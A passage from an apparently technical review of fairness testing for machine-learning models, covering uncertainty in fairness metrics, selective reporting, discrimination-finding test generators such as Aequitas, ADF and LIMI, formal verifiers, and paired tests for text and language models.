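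They then estimated how much of the variation each decision explained. The matching of training and test sets accounted for 37.5%, its combination with the cut-off for 31.3%, and the cut-off alone for 8.1%. Every other decision or combination, including the choice of model and the removal of race from the inputs, explained less than 1%.

Chance may explain part of the first figure. The smallest of the data's nine racial categories contains about one person in 10,000. Each way of matching the sets puts different people in the test set, where a single member of a tiny group can move that group's rate from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and found that each decision mattered about as much as before. But they would have found the same if each way of matching merely drew a new test set, so the repetition doesn't rule out chance. They don't claim that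 the same decisions would matter most elsewhere.

Most teams can't train 61,440 models and don't need to, because a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important decisions almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996 with the full results). This sample ranked the minor decisions poorly, however.

### The same model with a different score

Simson and colleagues then kept the same models and changed only the evaluation. They either compared each racial group separately or merged all minorities into one group, and either kept or excluded groups missing from the training data. They used the full test set or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens only. Combining these choices gave 28 ways to evaluate each model.

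For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. A model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 in another. The researchers strongly discourage some of these evaluation choices, such as excluding small groups, but included them because published studies make them, so the range is wider than careful testers would produce. It does show how much someone could improve a model's score by choosing a favorable evaluation, a practice that Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

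Testers can also get a favorable result by choosing which metrics to report. In the preprint of *Fair Enough*, the German Credit model counts as fair on 15 of the 26 prediction metrics, so a bank could report only those 15. Ferrara and colleagues warn that their own significance tests could be used for the same purpose, and they ask testers to report every metric they tried.

Random error alone can make a biased model look fair. Suppose a model's true statistical parity difference is −0.10 and a team measures it on ten separate test sets of 200 applicants. The most favourable of the ten results will be about 0 on average. If the team reports only that result, it can still give a correctly calculated interval, because the formula doesn't account for the nine results left out. A developer can get much the same answer without intending to deceive, by doubting each bad result, changing the split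 and stopping at the first good one.

Selecting which test results to report can also exaggerate unfairness. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair model has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result at the 5% level.

### When a gap justifies action

*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding what to do with an uncertain result. The rule uses the size of the gap, the estimated probability that the real gap exceeds a chosen limit, the width of the interval and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. The possible recommendations are to reduce the gap, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing.

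They applied their rule to 38 audits of benchmark datasets. A rule based only on the size of the gap recommended mitigation in 32 of them. Of those 32, their rule recommended mitigation in 8, collecting data in 20 and monitoring in 4. Nobody knows the right decision in these audits, so the change shows that the evidence was often thin by their standard, not that the 24 models were fair.

In simulations, where the correct answers are known, the simple rule raised false alarms in 37% of cases and missed real bias in 16%, while Fan and Wang's rule did so in 4% and 5%. The average penalty for its decisions was only 19% lower, probably because postponing a decision also carries a penalty. The exact rates need some caution, since Fan and Wang list a missed-bias rate of 0.46% for a policy of always mitigating, which by definition can't miss any.

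If the bias is real, waiting for more data lets the model keep harming people, and a group that is too small to test this year may still be too small next year. Fan and Wang's rule did worst in simulations where serious bias was very rare, because it waited too long. For rare but severe harms, they suggest pooling data from outside, sampling more of the group concerned, or acting as a precaution.

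Synthetic data is a weaker substitute. Ramineni and colleagues consider a bank that has no record of its applicants' race. They combine the bank's data with a census table through a shared column, such as occupation, and generate artificial applicants with complete records. In experiments on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, fairness metrics on this data were close to those on real data. However, one version of the method assumes that race is unrelated to savings or loan outcomes among people with the same occupation, which can hide a real disparity. Generating more rows also doesn't add information about real people. A confidence interval based on 100,000 artificial applicants would be very narrow even if the data used to generate them contained errors.

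### A reporting procedure

1. Besides the metric, the groups and the limit, fix the preparation of the data and the number of splits and training runs in the written test plan.
2. For every rate, give the number of people it counts in each group. "Refused men: 1" warns readers about a false omission rate better than any interval.
3. Give an interval for each gap and name the method. The formula or a bootstrap is adequate for large groups, while counts below about 30 call for a Bayesian interval or another small-sample method. If a group is too small for any conclusion, say so and keep it in the table.
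4. Repeat the full process on at least 20 random splits, and with several seeds if training is random. Report the median and the spread of the gaps, separately from the interval for the final model. A hundred splits of German Credit still contain only 1,000 borrowers, so dividing the spread by the square root of 100 would greatly understate the uncertainty.
5. With more than a few groups, compare the largest gap with the gaps that shuffled labels produce. If the report tests each group separately, state how many tests it includes and correct for that number.
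6. List the choices that a reasonable colleague might have made differently, and rerun the test with the alternatives. Changing only the evaluation requires no retraining. *Fairness Theatre* includes a small example, in which two mitigation methods run again with a different rule for deciding which group is disadvantaged.
7. Publish the results for every metric, group and set-up tested, with the planned one marked. Simson and colleagues warn against using a multiverse analysis to find the set-up with the best score.
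8. Compare the whole interval with the limit. The gap is within the limit if the entire interval is inside it and exceeds the limit if the entire interval is outside. Otherwise the result is undecided.

For the 200 loan applicants, the main entry would report selection rates of 0.81 for men (112 of 138) and 0.75 for women (about 46 of 62). It would give the difference as −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.07, and mark the result as undecided against a limit of ±0.10.

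## Generating test cases that expose individual discrimination

The 62 women in the test set were too few to settle whether the loan model treats men and women differently. A tester who can run the model can instead invent applicants, change their sex, and compare the decisions. Invented applicants can't show how a group fares in reality. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, each pair with different decisions shows with certainty that changing the applicant's sex changed the decision.

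### The definition applied to a loan applicant

An input can be written as (*p*, *n*), where *p* holds the protected attributes and *n* holds everything else. As Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, formulate it, (*p*, *n*) is an individual discriminatory instance of a model *f* if there is another valid input (*p*′, *n*) such that

*p*′ ≠ *p* and *f*(*p*′, *n*) ≠ *f*(*p*, *n*).

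If there are several protected attributes, at least one of them must differ.

Suppose a bank scores savings and years in the current job from 0 to 10. It gives 2 points for each level of savings, 1 point for each year in the job and 3 extra points to men, and it approves anyone with at least 20 points. A woman with savings of 6 and five years in her job has 17 points, so the bank refuses her. A man with the same record has 20 and gets the loan. Both inputs are individual discriminatory instances. With savings of 4 instead, the woman has 13 points and the man 16. The bank refuses both, so neither input counts as discriminatory under the definition, although the man still gets his extra points.

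The sexes get different decisions exactly when savings and job points add up to 17, 18 or 19. This happens in 16 of the 121 possible profiles (13%), all just below the cut-off. A tester could check every profile at this bank, but real models have far more possible inputs. The datasets used in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion. Most generators are designed to find inputs near the cut-off quickly when the tester can't see the scoring formula.

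### Themis and Aequitas

Themis, which changes the protected attribute of randomly drawn applicants, needs only the model's decisions. It stops when the margin of error falls below a limit the user has set:

margin of error = *z* × √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*r*]

Here *s* is the share of instances drawn so far that are discriminatory, *r* is the number of draws, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the bank above, a margin of five percentage points requires about 177 draws. That is more than the number of profiles, so sampling is worthwhile only for larger input spaces.

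Themis also stores each result for reuse and skips unnecessary combinations of attributes. If changing sex alone affects more than the permitted share of applicants, changing sex and race must affect at least as many, so Themis doesn't test that pair. Galhotra and colleagues found that skipping such combinations made test suites 100 to 1,000 times smaller on average.

Themis samples inputs without guidance, so it can easily miss rare discrimination. The stopping rule makes this worse. The formula gives a margin of zero when *s* is zero, so a run that finds no discrimination ends as soon as it passes the minimum number of draws. A thousand draws without a finding are consistent with a true rate of about 0.3%, which is more than 27,000 inputs in a space of 9.2 million.

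The Aequitas generator (not the audit toolkit of the same name) also needs only decisions, but it searches in two phases, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*. The global phase draws random inputs and keeps the discriminatory ones as seeds. The local phase makes small changes to the seeds' non-protected attributes, because inputs close to a discriminatory one are often discriminatory too. More directed versions of Aequitas track which changes succeed and make those more often.

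Giving the woman with 17 points one more year in her job raises her total to 18 and produces another discriminatory instance. At this bank, changing job tenure by a year usually keeps the total between 17 and 19, while changing savings by a level usually doesn't. Aequitas would therefore start to change job tenure more often than savings. It uses the same weighting for every seed, which works less well when different attributes matter for different applicants.

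### Symbolic generation

Software testers have long used symbolic execution to explore ordinary programs. A tool runs the program on one input and records the conditions that determined its path, such as "savings is at most 5". It then negates one condition and uses a constraint solver to find an input that takes the other branch.

A neural network has no such readable conditions, so Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, use LIME, a program that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the predictions for similar inputs. They build a small decision tree from LIME's results and treat the applicant's path through it as if it were a path through a program. LIME only queries the model, so the method doesn't need access to the model's weights.

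Suppose the tree for an applicant with savings of 4 and five years in the job has the path "savings at most 5, job tenure at most 8, refuse". Negating the first condition could produce an applicant with savings of 6 and five years in the job, who is the discriminatory instance from before. The generator uses two kinds of search:

- **Undirected search** negates conditions in which the tree has high confidence and drops the conditions that follow, in order to reach new parts of the input space.
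- **Directed search** begins once the generator has found an instance. It negates one low-confidence condition and keeps the others, so the new applicant probably gets the same treatment.

The generator picks starting points from four clusters of the training data in turn, to keep them varied. Its main weakness is that the tree only approximates the model, so an input built to follow a path in the tree may not get the output the tree predicts. Building explanations and solving constraints also takes time.

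### ADF and EIDIG

ADF, Zhang and colleagues' generator, is designed for neural networks and needs access to their gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the model's output changes as each input changes. ADF's global phase has five steps.

1. Take an applicant from the dataset and try every other value of the protected attribute. If any of them changes the decision, keep the applicant as a seed.
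2. Otherwise, choose the altered copy whose output differs most from the original's.
3. Calculate the gradient for both versions.
4. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, move that attribute one unit in the direction that pushes both versions towards the cut-off. Make the same change to both, so that they still differ only in the protected attribute.
5. Move any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit, and start again.

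If ADF starts with the woman who has savings of 4 and five years in her job, it raises both values by one. She now has 16 points and her male copy has 19, so the bank still refuses both applicants. Another step raises their scores to 19 and 22, and only the man gets the loan.

In the local phase, ADF instead uses gradients to favor changes that affect the output as little as possible. It chooses each attribute with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its gradients. At this bank, ADF would choose job tenure two-thirds of the time and savings one-third. Aequitas reaches a similar preference by trial and error, while ADF calculates it separately for each applicant.

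EIDIG is a faster variant of ADF. According to Huang and colleagues, it adds momentum to the global phase, so each step also depends on earlier gradients, and it calculates gradients less often in the local phase. They also note that both programs can get stuck where gradients are close to zero or where every small step makes the result worse. *MAFT* (2024) estimates the gradients from the model's outputs, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals, and its results are close to EIDIG's.

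### ExpGA

ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* to need only the model's predicted probabilities. They first use LIME to rank the attributes behind each prediction, then keep applicants for whom the protected attribute ranks high, with the threshold set so that about a fifth qualify.

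The program scores each candidate's fitness as the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities for its two versions, such as the man and the woman. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to enter the next round, where the program swaps blocks of attributes between pairs of candidates and randomly changes a few unprotected values.

At the example bank, an applicant with savings of 6 and two years in the job is not a discriminatory instance, and neither is one with savings of 3 and five years. If they swap job tenures, one of the resulting applicants has savings of 6 and five years in the job, which is a discriminatory instance. A swap like this can move far through the input space in one step, whereas a local search would need several. When Fan and colleagues kept ExpGA's seeds but replaced its genetic algorithm with random exploration, no more than 6% of the generated inputs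 were discriminatory, compared with an average of 49% for ExpGA.

### LIMI

The searches above can produce an applicant with a combination of values that no real person has. In Zhang and colleagues' example from the Adult dataset, one ADF step changes five fields. One of them is a missing country of origin, stored as code 100. ADF lowers it to 99, which is out of range, and then replaces it with 39, the highest valid code. This gives the applicant a country of origin because of how the dataset numbers countries.

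*Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LIMI, a method designed to generate more natural inputs. LIMI first trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the dataset. The GAN turns lists of random numbers, called latent vectors, into artificial people who resemble those in the data. LIMI then works with these vectors instead of the applicants' attributes.

1. Generate a million artificial applicants and record the model's prediction and confidence for each.
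2. Keep the confident predictions, balance approvals with refusals, and fit a flat boundary between the two among the latent vectors.
3. Move each vector straight onto this boundary, and add another point a short distance away on either side, because the flat boundary only approximates the model's real one.
4. Turn the three points back into applicants and change the protected attribute until one of them proves discriminatory.

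LIMI doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs data to train the GAN. Xiao and colleagues measure naturalness by comparing each column's distribution and the relationships between pairs of columns with the original data. LIMI scored above 80% in every test. This measure describes the whole set of inputs, so it is a poor check on whether any one generated person is realistic. A file with 20 columns has 190 pairs, so completely breaking the relationship between one pair would lower the score by about 0.3 percentage points at most.

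| Generator | Access to the model | What guides the next input |
|---|---|---|
| Themis | Decisions | Nothing, since each draw is random |
| Aequitas | Decisions | Which changes have succeeded so far |
| Symbolic generation | Predictions | Negated conditions from a local decision tree |
| ADF | Gradients | The gradients of both versions of an applicant |
| EIDIG | Gradients | The same, with momentum and fewer calculations |
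| ExpGA | Predicted probabilities | The gap in probability between the two versions |
| LIMI | Predictions and confidence scores | Closeness to an approximate decision boundary |

Of these seven, only Themis estimates how common discrimination is. The others search specifically for discriminatory cases, so their success rates measure how well the search works. A good generator might find all 16 discriminatory profiles at the example bank in 20 attempts, a success rate of 80%, even though only 13% of the bank's profiles are discriminatory.

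### Proving that no violation exists

A verifier can prove that a model has no discriminatory instances within a stated range of inputs, which even a very good search can't do. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) gives two copies of a neural network to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The conditions are that the inputs to the two copies differ only in protected attributes, every value lies within its permitted range, and the decisions differ.

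Any solution the solver finds is a discriminatory pair. If it proves that no solution exists, the model is certified for that range. If it runs out of time, the result is unknown, which is not evidence of fairness.

In the networks Fairify handles, each hidden neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. The solver has to consider both possibilities for every neuron, so 100 neurons give more than 10³⁰ combinations. Fairify reduces the work by dividing the inputs into smaller ranges. Within a small range, many neurons always output zero, so Fairify can remove them without affecting any decision.

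The example bank shows why smaller ranges help. Applicants with savings of at most 3 can earn at most 6 points for savings, 10 for job tenure and 3 for being a man. Their total can't exceed 19, so the bank refuses them all, and a verifier can certify this range without examining individual applicants. For savings from 4 to 10, the verifier would return a discriminatory pair. To certify the whole model, it has to certify every range.

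Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, also lets developers restrict the query, for example to salespeople who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week. A stricter option allows the two people to differ slightly in other attributes too, such as five years in age. If a query is still too slow, Fairify can remove neurons that were almost always inactive in simulations. The certificate then applies to the reduced network, so the developer has to deploy that network for the certificate to hold.

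PyFair, by Huang and colleagues, joins two copies of the model into one network that outputs 1 when their decisions differ, then explores that network's paths systematically. It can certify a model only if its description of the model is exact and it explores every path. PyFair also found discriminatory instances in models already retrained on ADF's or EIDIG's output, so retraining on the instances found by a search doesn't guarantee that none remain.

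*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) notes that a certificate doesn't make a model fairer, and builds certification into training instead. A certificate also covers no more than the flip test does. A verifier would have certified Amazon's delivery software with respect to race, because the software didn't use race explicitly.

### Which instances matter most

A generator can return thousands of instances, and a list of changed decisions doesn't show which are the most serious. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) ranks instances by the number of clearly different scores that one applicant receives as the protected attributes change. Its program, HyFair, uses a solver to certify the model or find a first instance. If it finds one, it searches at random for worse ones nearby. On one network trained on Adult, with 90 combinations of protected attributes, the worst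 profiles received 19 distinct scores. On average, about 4 of the 2,245 instances were that bad, so a developer could start with those.

Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, measure how much switching a protected attribute, such as race, changes the predicted probability of the favourable outcome. They generate realistic profiles of people and use the statistics of rare events to estimate the worst case. In their Adult example, switching race lowered the probability by an average of 0.04 for white people and raised it by an average of 0.03 for Black people. But the largest disadvantage expected in 1,000 predictions was 0.14 for white people and 0.42 for Black people.

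A mitigation method reduced the average odds difference from 0.05 to 0.02, but it raised the largest disadvantage expected in 2,000 predictions from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people and from 0.47 to 0.81 for Black people. These largest disadvantages are projections from about 50 extreme cases per group, so they are less certain than the averages.

### Unrealistic people and missed proxies

The main objection to all these generators is that changing one attribute and holding the rest fixed may not produce a plausible person. For example, changing only the sex in a husband's record in Adult produces a female husband. The model was probably never trained on such a record, so its answer may be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues say the disadvantage of this definition of fairness is that it ignores relationships between attributes.

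LIMI doesn't avoid the problem, because it generates a natural applicant but creates the second member of the pair by changing only the protected attribute. Xiao and colleagues defend the practice by reporting that protected attributes correlate little with the others, with an average of 0.09 for Adult and 0.10 for German Credit. An average this low can still hide a strong correlation, since one correlation of 0.6 and eleven of 0.05 also average about 0.10.

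Like Fan and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues treat gender as a protected attribute in a version of German Credit that has 600 of the 1,000 borrowers. Because the dataset's sex codes are faulty, flipping "gender" there may change a borrower's marital status instead.

The flip test also misses discrimination through proxies. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiring program that uses only college rank and years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the college rank (a higher number is worse). An applicant with 12 years of experience and a college ranked 15th scores −3 and is hired. As a member of the other group, the same person would have attended a college ranked 20th, scored −8 and been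 rejected. Flipping ethnicity alone would not change the decision because the program never reads it. When the researchers also adjusted the college rank, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants.

Flipping only the protected attribute is still a useful test, even when the altered person is implausible. If the decision changes, the model depends on that attribute, which is a real fault in the software, and the developer can look for its cause. But the changed decision is weaker evidence that the fault would harm any customer.

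### CausalFT and TabChange

CausalFT, a framework by Du and Chen, uses causal relationships to guide existing test generators. It estimates a causal graph from the training data, with arrows from the protected attribute through other attributes to the outcome. It then selects the attribute that the protected one directly affects most. On the Adult dataset, for example, age interacts strongly with marital status. The generator treats these two attributes as a set, so a pair of applicants may differ in both, and the search changes only the remaining attributes.

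Du and Chen report that CausalFT improved the underlying generator in 1,209 of 1,296 test cases and found up to 420 more fairness bugs. But CausalFT is designed to find more bugs and doesn't make the generated people more realistic. It lets marital status vary along with age without checking that the two are compatible, so a pair could include a very young widower.

Under the wider definition, CausalFT can also record age discrimination in a model that ignores age. This happens if the model uses marital status and makes different decisions for two applicants who differ in both age and marital status. The finding may be right if marital status is acting as a proxy for age, but it is wrong if the bank has a legitimate reason to consider marital status, so the tester has to examine the reason for each difference.

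Dahal, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue in *TabChange* that a changed record should be plausible but otherwise stay as close as possible to the original. Their method first calculates the mutual information between the protected attribute and each other attribute, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. If the relationships are weak, the method flips only the protected attribute.

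If a relationship is strong, TabChange trains three neural networks together. An encoder compresses each record, a discriminator predicts the protected attribute from the compressed version, and a decoder rebuilds the record using a value of the attribute that the user supplies. Because the encoder learns to remove anything that would help the discriminator, the decoder has to rely on the supplied value and adjusts related fields to match it. For example, changing the sex in a husband's record should also change "husband" to "wife" and leave most of the record unchanged.

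Dahal and colleagues tested TabChange on six benchmark datasets and one synthetic dataset. They counted how many altered records were both natural and closer to the originals than those of competing methods. TabChange did best in 8 of the 11 tests with one attribute and 3 of the 4 with several.

They prefer this approach to causal models because automatic methods often get causal relationships wrong and experts have to correct them. But TabChange learns from associations, which may reflect unfair treatment. If women in the data earn less for the same work, a realistic female version of a man may have a lower income. A lender might then refuse her because of her income, and the tester has to decide whether income is a legitimate reason or part of the discrimination. Verma and Rubin faced the same choice with employment length.

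A practical approach is to run both the plain flip and the adjusted version and report the results separately. The plain flip tests whether the model uses the attribute itself, and the adjusted version tests whether related attributes carry its influence. Before using any generator, a tester can write a short script that flips the attribute for every real person in the test data, so that at least one member of each pair is a real person.

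### Paired tests for text

The same method works for text. The tester changes a word that identifies a group, such as a name, a pronoun or a nationality, and compares the model's outputs for the two versions. For example, if a model labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic, the label should not change when only the ethnic group mentioned in the comment changes.

Zhang and colleagues extended ADF to text classifiers. They list the words for each protected attribute (160 values for "country") and replace any such word in a text with each of the others in turn. If the predicted label doesn't change, ADF uses gradients to find an influential word elsewhere in the text and replaces it with a similar one in both the original and the altered text.

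Finding a suitable replacement for a word is harder than changing a number in a table. In the paper's example, ADF compares "African" with "Latino" and looks for a substitute for "Jews". Its ten "synonyms" include "Christians", "Germans" and "Nazis", because the program looks for words that appear in similar contexts, and such words can have very different meanings. The resulting pair still differs only in "African" and "Latino", but the comment's original meaning has changed.

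ExpGA uses a graph of related words to build pairs such as "actor" and "actress". When a word has no counterpart, it adds a gender label, so "master" becomes "male master" and "female master". One of its sample film reviews calls a director a "master of pace" and then refers to him as "he". Changing only "master" to "female master" would leave the pronoun as "he", an inconsistency like that of a data record listing a female husband. To avoid this, a test has to change every name, pronoun and title that refers to the same person.

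Only 1% to 6% of ExpGA's text inputs exposed discrimination. Fan and colleagues explain that a word in a sentence has few substitutes that preserve grammar and meaning, whereas a value in a table has many.

### Paired tests for language models

A large language model can write a whole answer instead of choosing a label, so the tester also has to decide how to compare answers. The simplest approach is to make the model choose from fixed options. For example, a prompt can describe a loan application and ask for "approve" or "refuse", and the tester can change only the applicant's name, using names associated with different groups. For longer answers, the tester can compare scores for sentiment or helpfulness, but the program that assigns the scores may itself be biased.

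Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model approves each application 80% of the time whatever the applicant's name, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A tester who runs each application once with each of two names and counts every disagreement as bias would report bias in about a third of applications, although the name has no effect.

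When the software's decisions vary randomly between runs, the solution is to run each version of a test case many times and compare the approval rates. If the rates are 80% and 70%, a 95% confidence interval for the gap excludes zero only after more than 140 runs of each version. Reducing the randomness lowers the number of runs needed, but the test may then not reflect the settings that customers use.

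Names can suggest age, class and nationality as well as sex or ethnicity, so a test that uses one name per group can't separate these effects. It should use several names per group and report the results for each name. The tester must also choose tasks for which the characteristic is irrelevant. Sex should not affect a lending decision, for example, but a model that recommends medical screening should take it into account.

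Gradient-guided search requires access to a language model's weights. Developers usually offer commercial models as online services, so testers mostly rely on prompts and answers. The choice of prompts therefore matters more, because testing many variations of a loan application doesn't show how the model writes job references. The coverage check in CAFFE, the 2025 framework for testing language models, addresses the related problem of test cases that leave out some forms of bias.

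## How test generators are compared

Rankings of test generators disagree because the order depends on what researchers count, where each search starts and how the developers trained the model under test.

### Count, share and time

Researchers usually report how many individual discriminatory instances a generator found, what share of its generated inputs were discriminatory, and how long the search took. *Contexts Matter* (Du and Chen, 2024) reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing and found that most use the share of discriminatory inputs.

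These measures can conflict. In the example bank from the previous section, 16 of the 121 possible profiles are discriminatory. Suppose generator A tries every profile, while generator B chooses its profiles carefully and stops after 15.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles tried | 121 | 15 |
| Discriminatory profiles found | 16 | 12 |
| Share of profiles tried | 13% | 80% |
| Time | 12 seconds | 30 seconds |

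A does better on count and time, and B does better on share. A developer who plans to retrain the model on the instances wants as many as possible, while someone who has to read every test case wants few wasted ones. The share can also fall when a tool searches more thoroughly. If B needs another 50 tries to find the last four profiles, its share falls from 80% to 25%, even though it has now found them all.

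The number of discriminatory instances reported also depends on how they are counted. If the protected attribute is age, recorded in whole years from 17 to 90, each profile has 74 versions that differ only in age. If just one version gets a different decision, all 74 meet the definition of a discriminatory instance, because each has a counterpart that the model treats differently. One paper could therefore report 74 instances where another, counting profiles, would report one.

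Even when instances are counted the same way, the ranking of generators can depend on the seeds a search starts from. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022) compared four generators using their usual seeds and seeds chosen by a new method. The table gives the average number of instances found across seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

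| Seeds | Aequitas | Symbolic generation | ADF | EIDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 123 | 371 | 3,621 | 3,097 |
| New method | 3,225 | 415 | 4,228 | 4,285 |

With ordinary seeds, ADF ranked first and Aequitas last. With the new seeds, EIDIG narrowly ranked first and Aequitas overtook symbolic generation. The new seeds took less than three seconds to produce, and 41.5% of them gave the search a discriminatory instance to start from, compared with 4.1% of randomly drawn seeds. Aequitas's low score therefore came mostly from poor starting points rather than from its local search.

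### How the model under test changes the result

Generators also perform differently on different models. In 41 of the 53 papers that Du and Chen reviewed, the evaluation assumed one fixed condition for each of three things: how well the developers had tuned the model, how they had sampled the training data, and how accurate the labels were. Du and Chen tested whether these assumptions matter by varying one condition at a time:

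- **Tuning.** They changed nine settings of a neural network, such as its learning rate and number of layers.
- **Selection bias.** They changed how much of the training data with a given label came from each group, usually between 10% and 90%.
- **Label bias.** They changed the share of favourable labels, which for German Credit ranged from 33% to 67%.

For comparison, the study also tested an ideal model with good tuning and neither kind of bias. It used ten settings for each condition and ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 datasets, with a budget of 1,000 for each generator. Five measures of test coverage guided the searches in turn, and each search produced a coverage score and a share of discriminatory instances. This gave 12 × 3 × 10 × 3 × 10 = 10,800 cases, each repeated 30 times.

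The 12 datasets and three generators give 36 comparisons with the ideal model for each condition.

| Changed condition | Generator found a larger share than on the ideal model |
|---|---|
| Poor tuning | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| Selection bias | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Label bias | 23 of 36 (64%) |

Du and Chen conclude that poor tuning makes discrimination harder to find in 58% of cases, while biased data makes it easier. The 58% covers every case in which discrimination did not become easier to find, including at least one tie, for EIDIG on German Credit. These percentages are weak evidence of a general direction. If the 36 comparisons were coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 13 would occur about 13% of the time. The real comparisons are less informative than independent tosses, because three generators run on the same dataset tend to get similar results.

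The evidence that conditions affect the results at all is much stronger. For every combination of dataset, generator and coverage measure, the share of discriminatory instances differed significantly between some of the ten settings. The ranking of the generators also changed with the conditions. On German Credit, EIDIG had the best average rank under ideal conditions (2.2, compared with 2.6 for ADF and 2.8 for Aequitas; lower is better) but the worst with label bias (2.8, compared with 2.2 for the other two).

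Du and Chen attribute the pattern to the difficulty of the search. They argue that poor tuning gave the search less guidance towards inputs with high coverage, while biased data gave it more. A simpler explanation for the effect of biased data is that models trained on it discriminate more often, so any search finds more instances of discrimination. Testing random inputs on each model would help distinguish between the two explanations.

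### Coverage as a guide

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. It is modeled on code coverage in ordinary software testing, which measures how much of a program's code the tests run. If tests with higher coverage also found more discrimination, coverage could help a tester decide when to stop testing.

Du and Chen found that the correlation with the share of discriminatory instances depends on the measure. Basic neuron coverage and two "surprise" measures, which score how unusual the test inputs are, usually rose along with that share. By their scoring, two boundary measures, NBC and SNAC, which track neurons with extreme activations, usually moved in the opposite direction. Most of the correlations were weak when tuning varied and moderate to strong when the data were biased.

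Du and Chen advise against using the boundary measures when the data may be biased, but their scoring makes the negative correlation they found hard to interpret. They treat low boundary coverage as better, so they converted both measures to make higher scores better before calculating the correlations. If the conversion simply reversed the scale, the negative correlation means that tests with more boundary coverage found more discrimination. A generator that tried to increase boundary coverage might then do well.

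*NeuronFair* (2021) uses a narrower measure, the coverage of "biased neurons", which its method identifies as responsible for discrimination. In one layer of a network trained on Adult, NeuronFair's test instances activated all 24 biased neurons, while EIDIG's activated 18 and ADF's 15. The paper uses this result to explain why NeuronFair is more effective. But NeuronFair directs its search towards these neurons, so it was likely to score highest on this measure.

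### Head-to-head results

Three recent evaluations differ a good deal in what they compare and how much computation they allow.

| Method | Baseline | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFT | The same six generators without it | 10,000 unique inputs, 10 runs | Better in 1,209 of 1,296 cases (93%) |
| PyCT, the search program behind PyFair | Fairify | 1,500 starting inputs for PyCT, 1,800 seconds for Fairify | Found discrimination in 23 of 25 models, compared with 19 |
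| Extreme-value approach | Average effect of switching the attribute | 1,200 seconds to collect cases, 20 repeats | Found discrimination in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 10 |

CausalFT's evaluation is the best controlled of the three, because each generator had the same budget with and without CausalFT. Du and Chen used four models, three metrics and eight datasets, each with two or three protected attributes. After the search, CausalFT repairs or discards pairs that differ in a related attribute as well as the protected one, so the final count uses the ordinary definition of a discriminatory instance.

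Only 432 of the 1,296 cases measure discriminatory instances. The others measure the statistical parity and equal opportunity gaps among the generated people, and a larger gap counts as a better result. A generator could produce a statistical parity gap by generating rich men and poor women, even if the model ignored sex. Calculating the equal opportunity gap also requires each person's true outcome, which a generated person doesn't have.

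The 93% figure also does not measure the size of the improvements. For a logistic regression tested for sex discrimination on Adult, CausalFT raised ADF's share of discriminatory instances from 17.5% to 18.0%. For one neural network tested for race discrimination on the Crime dataset, it raised symbolic generation's share from 19.0% to 25.4%. That is 640 more instances in 10,000, although the paper gives 420 as the largest gain.

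Du and Chen also replaced CausalFT's causal analysis with a correlation ranking from FairRF, a mitigation method. CausalFT did better in 831 cases (64%). This figure understates its advantage because the two methods chose the same related attribute for six of the 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, so 432 results were bound to be identical. Where their choices differed, CausalFT did better 96% of the time.

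In the PyFair study, Huang and colleagues compared Fairify with PyCT, which checks one applicant at a time, rather than with PyFair itself. PyCT found discrimination in five models where Fairify found none, and the reverse was true for one model. But Fairify had to stop after 1,800 seconds, and PyCT took longer than that on three of the 23 models where it found discrimination. Applying the same limit to PyCT's reported times would reduce its lead to 20 models against Fairify's 19. Even this comparison is approximate, because PyCT ran in 30 parallel processes and the two programs' times measure different things. Huang and colleagues reasonably describe the tools as complementary.

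In a separate test that varied several protected attributes at once, PyFair found discrimination in 15 of 17 models. One of those searches took more than 11 hours. The researchers also ran PyFair on five models they had made fair by cutting the connections from the protected attribute. It certified two as fair and ran out of time on the other three.

The extreme-value approach measures the size of the worst effects, so a count of instances would not suit it. Monjezi and colleagues report discrimination if the worst effects expected in two groups differ by more than 0.05, and they apply the same limit to the difference in average effects. Extreme values usually vary more than averages, so part of the 19-to-10 result may come from using one limit for both. The more useful comparison is with conditional value at risk, another measure of extreme cases, which missed significant discrimination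 against the unprivileged group in 18 of the 40 cases.

### What a high count says about people

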